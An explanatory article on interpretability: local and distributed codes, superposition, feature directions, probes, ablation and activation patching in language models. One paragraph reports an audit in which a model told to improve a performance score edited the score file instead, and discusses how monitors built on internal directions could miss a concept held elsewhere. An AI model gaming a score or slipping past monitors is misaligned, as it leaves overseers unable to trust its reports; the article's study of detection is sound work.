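# How concepts are organised and located inside neural networks

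## What it means to ask where a concept is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on many numbers, called its weights. Programmers choose the layout of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a body of examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After training, it can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although no programmer entered any fact about France. Something in the weights must carry that fact, and something in the numbers the network computes while processing the sentence must represent France rather than Poland. Asking where the concept France is, and which other concepts lie close to it, means asking about those numbers.

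A "concept" here is a property of the input or of the situation that a person can name, such as "mentions France", "is in French" or "contains a dog". France is a good running example because it can appear in very different kinds of input: an English question about the capital of France, a French sentence about a leaking tap, which is linked to the country only by its language, or a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with no text. A person connects all three with France at once. A network might use one shared internal state for them, three unrelated ones, or something messier, and the way engineers build networks doesn't determine which.

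### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the neuron, or unit. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is one number. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and one line describes all of it:

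h = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, each row of the matrix W holds the weights of one neuron, b holds the biases, σ is the fixed function and h is the list of outputs. The next layer takes h as its input, and so on to the end of the network.

The list h is the layer's activation vector for that input. If the layer has 4,000 neurons, h has 4,000 numbers and can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, arrange the activation vectors for many inputs as a matrix with a row for every neuron and a column for every input. Each column is the whole layer's response to one input, and each row is one neuron's responses to all the inputs. Researchers search the rows to find a "France neuron" and compare the columns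 to find a France direction.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of their structure. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every later layer takes its input from these vectors and adds its output to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to one another through it. A final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token that could come next.

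Two kinds of layer do the adding. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") consists of ordinary neurons like those above, and it works on one token position at a time. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, a head adds to position i the quantity

W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

where A_ij says how heavily position i draws on position j, and the two matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head picks up there and in what form it passes it on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the division of labour with a bridge. Attention heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer there combines them into the landmark. In "The capital of France is", the model has to predict "Paris" at the position of the word "is",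 where there is no trace of France until some head brings it over.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. This is one reason to expect superposition, where a model represents more features in a space than the space has dimensions.

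### Three senses of "where"

One way to say where a concept is located is to give a layer and particular units in it. In 2021, OpenAI reported finding neurons for high-level concepts, including geographical regions and famous people, in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. If one of those neurons responds to photographs of Paris and little else, its layer and index are a good answer to where the network represents Paris.

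Another answer is a direction in activation space. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this answer, which is that an activation vector is roughly a sum Σ f_i d_i. Each d_i is a fixed direction that stands for one property (a feature), and each f_i measures how strongly that property is present. Most of the f_i are zero. Under this assumption, France can have a direction without having its own neuron. The direction may involve thousands of neurons, each contributing a little, and each of those neurons may contribute to many other directions.

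Directions are the only sensible choice for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would not change what the model does. Coordinate number 17 therefore has no special meaning. The France direction turns with everything else and keeps its angles to the other directions. MLP neurons are different because the function σ acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would generally change the result.

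Relations between concepts can be directions too. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, Li and colleagues found that the step from Austria to Vienna runs roughly parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. The match was poor in the raw activations, partly because one strong direction tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is a long word. The pattern became clear only after they projected out such distractors.

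Some concepts follow a curve rather than a straight line. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects examples, such as the months of the year, which lie on a loop in language models. In a small network that Goodfire trained to predict images of a car on a hill, moving the activation along the curve moved the car smoothly over the slope, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled pictures. Treating a concept as a direction is still a useful first approximation, and it may be enough for a concept such as a single country.

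The last sense of "where" is causal and refers to the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Researchers identify these parts by intervening in the model's computation. In activation patching, they run the model on "The capital of France is", run it again on "The capital of Poland is", and copy the output of one attention head from the second run into the first. If this makes "Warsaw" more likely relative to "Paris", the head helps produce the answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, use a refinement called path patching. They start with the heads that have the largest direct effect on the scores of the two answers, then find the heads that influence those, and work backwards through the model.

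For the capital question, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10, that pass the name of the country to the final position. The first of these heads can also do part of the work of looking up the capital. Given only the initial vector for a country, its matrices produce some correct capitals.

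These answers can disagree, as an experiment from July 2026 illustrates. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers computed, for each word in a model's vocabulary, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They then swapped the France direction for the China direction at every position, across a band of middle layers, while the model answered questions about France. Its answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to China's, so the model evidently used the same direction to look up several different facts. Across a wider set of concepts and questions, the swap made the expected answer the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, so the evidence is much stronger for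 countries.

The same researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped its internal direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The Spanish direction was active in all of these tasks. So a concept can have a clear direction in the model, while the parts that cause a particular behaviour get the same information some other way.

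Where a concept is located matters to people who inspect, monitor or edit AI systems. As Li and colleagues observe, it can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a harmless-looking answer is deceptive. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model had the task of improving a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The direction for "manipulation" was active as the model typed the false values. A monitor could check for that direction, but it would work only to the extent that the model doesn't also represent the concept elsewhere. If the model handled the same idea separately in French, a monitor built on English text might miss it. Similarly, a developer who removes dangerous knowledge from one place needs to know whether the model can still reach it through a picture or another language.

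### What "near" can mean

The order of the neurons within a layer of a standard network is arbitrary, so two neurons being close together in that order doesn't indicate that they represent related concepts, such as France and Paris. In the brain, by contrast, neighbouring patches of cortex often do related work.

To see why, suppose a layer has two neurons, which output 3 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies these by 2 and 5. It receives 3×2 + 1×5 = 11. If the two neurons swap places and each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, the next neuron receives 1×5 + 3×2, which is again 11. The same holds for every input and for any reordering of a layer of any size. If W and b are the layer's weights and biases, V is the next layer's weights and P is the matrix that does the reordering, then replacing W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged.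 *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the general rule for any number of layers. Ten neurons can be arranged in more than three and a half million equivalent orders. Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered, since the model adds their outputs together.

Some positions in a network do carry meaning. A layer's depth matters because each layer takes its input from what the earlier ones produced. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that in convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image or a sequence, the positions inside a filter correspond to positions in the input, and rearranging them changes what the network does.

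That leaves three usable meanings of "near", which need not agree. Two features can be near in direction, when the angle between them is small. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features can also be near in activity, when they tend to be active on the same inputs. Li and colleagues measure this by counting how often two features are both active within the same 256 tokens. Or they can be near in connection, when the output of one strongly affects the other through the weights. In a transformer, features many layers apart can be near in this sense, and Elhage and colleagues calculate the connection by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another.

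Distances between activation vectors can change even when the function a network computes does not. Reordering the neurons preserves all distances and angles, but some other changes that preserve the function do not. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles differences along that neuron's axis. Theiss and colleagues showed that two networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than they need can compute exactly the same function while having almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. Choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights reduces this variation, and features are then weighted in proportion to their contribution to the output. Large language models have many layers, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them, but it is still a good reason to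 want causal evidence alongside any map of distances.

### What might put concepts near one another

Concepts may be grouped by subject matter. France would then lie near Paris, Provence and the Eiffel Tower, and the question about the capital and the photograph would activate overlapping sets of features. The French sentence about the tap would lie elsewhere, with plumbing. Li and colleagues found roughly this kind of grouping on a coarse scale, where features active on code and mathematics also point in similar directions.

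The network may instead group concepts by their computational role, or what it does with them. In the capital question, the network has to look up France, so France would belong with Poland and Japan, and with the attention heads that carry any country's name to the end of the sentence. The photograph would belong with whatever recognises landmarks, and the tap sentence with whatever handles French spelling and agreement. On this view, a small change of task should matter a great deal, and *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) gives an example. Models that recall a capital from memory first build up the country in the residual stream, then add an update that turns it into the city. When the text already contains the answer, this pattern disappears, and attention layers can copy the capital from the text.

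If a network groups concepts by modality (the type of input, such as text or image) or by language, the three encounters should end up in three places, one each for English text, French text and pictures. The evidence for both kinds of grouping is mixed. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports some neurons that respond almost only to images and some that respond almost only to text, but also some that respond to both, such as a neuron for airplanes and airports. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists features that it associates with French. One, in an early MLP layer, responds most strongly to "Quebec" and to the word "France", even when "France" is written in Korean or Chinese, so it looks more like a feature for a topic than for a language. Several in later layers, however, respond to ordinary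 French words such as "même" and "toujours".

Finally, depth would group features by stage of processing. Near the input, we would expect the word "France" as a string of letters, the accents in the French sentence, and the edges and iron latticework in the photograph. The country itself would come in the middle, and near the output would come the next word, which is "Paris" in one case and a French word in another. The Anthropic researchers saw something like the middle and late stages of this pattern. Their readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model, abstract concepts in the middle, and predictions of the next word in the last few layers.

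More than one of these could be true, and different ones might be true at different depths in the network. Experiments can separate them because they make opposite predictions about particular pairs. The photograph of the Eiffel Tower and the written word "Paris" should be close together if the network organises concepts mainly by topic, and far apart if it organises them mainly by modality. A French sentence about a leaking tap and its English translation should likewise be close together if topic matters most, and far apart if language does.

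## One neuron per concept, or many

Suppose a network uses a layer of ten neurons, each either on or off, to represent countries. The simplest scheme gives each country its own neuron, so one is on only for France, another only for Poland, and the layer can represent at most ten countries. This is a local code, meaning that each concept has a neuron that is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. You can therefore tell whether the input is about France by checking one neuron.

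In a distributed code, each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many concepts. If every combination of on and off can stand for a country, ten neurons provide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and knowing whether one neuron is on rules out only half of them. A sparse code is a distributed code in which each pattern has only a few active neurons. If exactly three of the ten neurons are on in each pattern, there are 120 patterns.

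Sparse and local codes are easily confused because both leave most neurons silent. A code is sparse if few neurons are active at once, and local if one active neuron is enough to identify the concept. The three-of-ten code is sparse but not local, since each neuron belongs to 36 of the 120 patterns and finding it on still leaves 36 possible countries.

Distributed codes can be ambiguous when two concepts are present together. If neurons 1, 2 and 3 represent France and neurons 4, 5 and 6 represent Poland, a sentence about both countries activates all six. A sentence about two other countries, one represented by neurons 1, 2 and 4 and the other by 3, 5 and 6, activates the same six. A local code avoids this ambiguity because each country has its own neuron.

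### Grandmother cells

In neuroscience, the extreme local code is known as the grandmother cell, an imagined brain cell that is active only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. The name comes from a comic story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students around 1969. Critics used it to make local coding look absurd, since a brain would need a cell for everything it could recognise, and would lose its concept of the grandmother if one cell died.

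Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, argued for representing each concept with many neurons, mainly because this helps a network generalise. If chimpanzees and gorillas have overlapping patterns of activity, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions changes weights that the gorilla pattern also uses, so it also predicts that gorillas like onions. With one neuron per animal, nothing would carry over. Sharing neurons between concepts also means that damage to a few neurons slightly blurs many memories instead of deleting one. But Hinton and his colleagues acknowledged that neurons that respond to broad, overlapping ranges of things can encode those things precisely only when few are present at once.

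Bowers (2009), in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*, replied that the critics were attacking an exaggerated version of the idea. In his account, a grandmother cell can respond weakly to other women who look similar, as long as its activity stands for the grandmother, and a brain can keep many copies of it. In 2014, Bowers and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, which reads its input step by step while updating an internal state, to hold several words in memory at once. The network developed neurons for individual letters and words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words. This suggests that the France-and-Poland problem can itself lead a network to develop local codes.

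Whether a code counts as local also depends on which concepts are considered. A neuron that responds to pointed ears is a local code for pointed ears and one part of a distributed code for cats. Some disagreements about real neurons are about which concepts to consider.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron's selectivity measures how much more strongly it responds to one class of inputs than to the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used this definition:

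selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

The sentiment neuron is a famous example of a selective neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one unit came to track whether a review was favourable or unfavourable. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.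 When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match.

So the unit carries information about sentiment, and changing it affects the network's output. These results don't establish that the unit is necessary, because the other 4,095 units might together contain the same information.

Morcos and colleagues tested directly whether image classifiers need their selective units. They used ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity of part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. They held units at a fixed value and measured the loss of accuracy. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted this loss. Many selective units were dispensable, and some units with no clear preference mattered more.

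However, Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing one unit from an image classifier barely changes its overall accuracy but can badly hurt its accuracy on a few particular classes. These losses have little effect on the overall figure because it is an average over hundreds of classes. A unit's importance therefore depends on the class being considered, and a unit can be important for one breed of dog and for nothing else.

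The same distinction affects how researchers search language models. Some methods look for neurons that are active unusually often on, for example, French text. Others estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses contribution to find neurons involved in knowledge of particular cultures, on the grounds that activation frequency may be unsuitable for this purpose.

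### Neurons with more than one meaning

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example, from an image classifier called InceptionV1 that Google built in 2014, is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. For some time, this figure was used to illustrate how hard it is to interpret language models neuron by neuron.

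A network's design affects how easily people can interpret its neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an experiment in which changing the fixed function inside each neuron raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly make sense of from 35% to 60%. But the change may have hidden other features more deeply. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even in models of this kind, automatic descriptions of neurons become less accurate towards the later layers.

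Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features point along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the next layer can read either feature without interference from the other. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

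### How superposition works

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made that argument for very small networks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions on a layer with fewer dimensions than features. The first is that every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, meaning that the two are not at right angles. The second is that some decoder can still recover each feature almost perfectly from the activation vector.

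A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

To find out whether training makes use of that room, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

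x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, and errors on important features count for more.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

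The ReLU makes this difference because it removes some of the errors caused by overlapping directions. If only feature i is active, at full strength, the reading for another feature j is W_j · W_i + b_j, which ought to be zero. Without a ReLU, any overlap between the two directions, positive or negative, causes an error. With a ReLU, a negative reading becomes zero, so there is no error. A slightly negative bias b_j lets the ReLU remove the effect of small positive overlaps as well.

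Three features in two dimensions are enough to see the whole mechanism. Let the features be "is in French", "is about plumbing" and "mentions chess", and space their directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- plumbing: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of them overlap by −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. With the bias at zero, the network reads the features as follows.

| Features present | h | Readings for French, plumbing, chess | After the ReLU |
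|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and plumbing | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose a layer represents three features, French, plumbing and chess, as evenly spaced directions in two dimensions. A French sentence about the weather activates only the French feature, which is read correctly. A French sentence about a leaking tap activates both French and plumbing, and each reduces the other's reading by half, to 0.5. A text that is only half in French and unrelated to plumbing could produce the same French reading. If the sentence about the tap also mentions chess, the three directions cancel and the layer looks exactly as it does when no feature is present.

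How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three is active independently half of the time. Then 57% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, and the scheme usually fails. If each is active 10% of the time, the figure is about 10%, and at 1% it is about 1%. Most properties of text are rare in this way, since few sentences mention chess. (Real features don't occur independently, and Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between features that often occur together can help the network rebuild them.)

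Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can calculate with features in superposition, using absolute value as the test case. They cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but how much occurs in a large language model, and in which parts, is a separate empirical question.

### Single neurons in large language models

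Work from 2026 has considerably weakened the assumption that neurons in language models mix too many concepts to be worth studying directly. Most researchers had assumed this for several years, so they worked with substitutes such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they looked for the smallest set of neurons that would keep the model choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent", with the rest of the MLP neurons held at their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough, similar to the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because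 they used the output of the whole MLP layer, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Suppressing two neurons associated with Texas made the model name another state's capital. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing the activity of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the name of the state. That neuron comes very close to having a single job. But 257 neurons were influential for the Dallas question, and the researchers picked out 23 of them by hand because their descriptions looked meaningful. The 200 neurons that distinguish singular from plural are also far from a local code and form a sparse one instead.

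In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the base version of the same model for groups of neurons, without choosing tasks in advance. They estimated which neurons influenced the next word on each of ten million prompts, grouped those that repeatedly appeared together, and tested the groups on new text. One group consists of six neurons in six different layers that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Without them, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The median was 0.053 when they instead removed all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers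 except these six and four others that are active on almost everything.

The same group shows that a neuron can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. The strongest of the six, in layer 14, produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, yet removing any one of the six while the other five remain changes almost nothing. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore find the critical neuron in the copying group but miss all six in the "an" group.

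These small groups account for a limited part of the model. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of the groups dealt with stock phrases, the suppression of particular words, or formatting. An AI model classified only 9% as concerning a topic such as football, though the researchers warn that its classifications may be inaccurate. The method can miss groups, so the true share could be higher than 10.3%, but the results give little support to the idea that each topic has its own few neurons.

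*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to make the cat-and-car neuron famous, makes a much bolder claim. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that neuron, which instead detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, and that a later revision of the essay says it still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the link between them. According to the essay, other neurons come to respond to additional, related things during training. One began with "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself".

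In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% reported in 2023. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large change, but the 2023 test was much stricter than looking for one main meaning, since it required a short explanation to predict most of a neuron's activity.

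Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes the same complaint. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also objects in the Hindustan Times that a neuron with a clear meaning may do something else in combination with others, so labelling every neuron would not give a complete picture. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, quotes a harsher critic, Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, which seems about right. The V-shape account is convincing for one neuron, but the 90% figure needs a stricter test before it can be relied on much.

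Even if most neurons have one main function, a model may need a great many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of MLP neurons that 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it had to keep about twenty times as many. The post is pseudonymous and has not been peer reviewed, but its result fits the others. Individual neurons can be readable while the model's state on any one token still involves a very large number of them.

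### A direction without a neuron

A model could have both readable neurons and superposition if they occur in different parts of it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, because the residual stream has much more to compress and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. The argument rests on toy models and general considerations, so it could well be wrong. If it is right, a single neuron may be a good place to look for a step in a calculation, while the concepts that pass between layers are represented only as directions.

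Rotating all the directions in the three-feature example by 45 degrees leaves the angles between them and the readings in the table unchanged. But French now points along (0.71, 0.71), plumbing along (−0.97, 0.26) and chess along (0.26, −0.97), so each of the two neurons responds to all three features. If a researcher ablates the first neuron and presents each feature separately, the French reading falls from 1 to 0.5, the plumbing reading to 0.07 and the chess reading to 0.93. A French sentence unrelated to plumbing also now gives a small plumbing reading of 0.18. The layer still has an exact direction for French, but neither neuron represents French on its own.

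## Readable, used or stored: three meanings of "located here"

A layer can have an exact direction for French even if no later layer uses it. So saying that a concept "is located" in a layer is ambiguous, and researchers have meant at least three different things by it. A concept is readable in a layer if someone can tell from the layer's activation vector whether the concept is present. The network uses the concept there if changing the activations that represent it changes the output accordingly. The layer stores a piece of knowledge if its weights hold it, whatever text the model is processing.

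Even in ordinary cases, information can be located somewhere in one of these senses but not another. While a language model processes a cake recipe, its weights still store the capital of France, but its activations probably contain no trace of Paris. When it completes "The capital of France is", it uses the attention head that carries the country's name to the last word, although the fact may be stored somewhere else. In Anthropic's experiment with Spanish passages, the Spanish direction was readable while the model continued the text, but the model didn't use it to do so.

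### Readable: probes and their controls

Researchers use a probe to test whether a concept is readable. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activation vectors while the network stays unchanged. To build one for "mentions France", they run several thousand sentences through the network, save one layer's vector h for each sentence, and label each sentence yes or no. Training finds weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b positive for the yes sentences and negative for the no sentences. This probe is linear, and w is a candidate for the France direction. The probe's score is the share of new sentences it classifies correctly. The score needs a baseline, because if only one sentence in ten mentions France, a probe that always answers no is right 90% of the time.

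A more awkward problem is that the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. If the vectors only identify each word, the probe could memorise that "Lyon", "Provence" and "Normandy" are labelled "yes", and score well even though the network doesn't group them together.

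Their remedy is a control task that the probe can only solve by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

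| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These three probes score almost the same on the real labels. Even the linear probe memorises many arbitrary labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns them almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

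Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about which layer represents a property better. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

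That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because if some layers make words easier to memorise than others, the control score depends on the layer as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its probe, which prompts the language model, reached 74.5% on random labels and so looked like the least selective in the comparison, although a separate test in the paper had ranked it the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring, roughly, how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes many bits to describe, so memorising automatically counts against it.

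Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones test for the specific shortcut a probe could take in a given experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in. Early states recover it more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

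A good score for a simple probe against a suitable control shows that the information is present and that the probe can extract it, but not that any later layer does. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, because the layer may encode it along a curve or at a different word in the sentence.

### Deleting what the probe found

A natural next step is to delete the probe's direction from the activation vector and see whether the model gets worse. If ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

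h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the change in performance after deleting a probe's direction doesn't show whether the model needs the concept, though researchers often take a large drop as evidence that it does and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons that both hold the value y, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second neuron. If the next layer relies on the first neuron, performance drops sharply even though the information is still there. Performance doesn't change if the next layer relies on the second neuron instead, even though the model may depend on y completely.

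Jiang found the same thing in small networks he trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After he deleted one direction, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, a transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, but the nesting depth remained just as readable.

To remove all the information a linear probe could read, Jiang trained a probe, deleted its direction, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% when he deleted the same number of random directions, so these models relied on the readable information. But probes read that information best several layers above the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

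This is a single-author preprint on models with at most 410 million parameters, and the procedure can miss information that a linear probe can't detect. But the basic check, training one new probe after the deletion, takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it.

### Used: what to put in place of a removed part

Ablation doesn't need a probe, but later layers still expect a number from whatever part a researcher removes, and the choice of number matters.

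Zero, the obvious replacement value, is often a bad choice. Activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so zeroing them can put the rest of the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). For example, if a neuron's output always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, later layers can treat it as a constant 5 plus a small signal. Setting it to zero moves it 25 times as far from 5 as it ever normally gets, and the model may then break down for reasons unrelated to the signal.

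Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, here 5, which removes the signal but keeps the constant. But averages can be unnatural too. A neuron that outputs 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the rest averages 5, a value it never outputs.

Activation patching avoids this by replacing the component's value with its value from another real input. It also answers a more specific question, because it can only reveal components that respond differently to the two inputs. If the inputs are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is", a head that detects a request for a capital behaves the same way in both, so patching it has no effect, however important it is.

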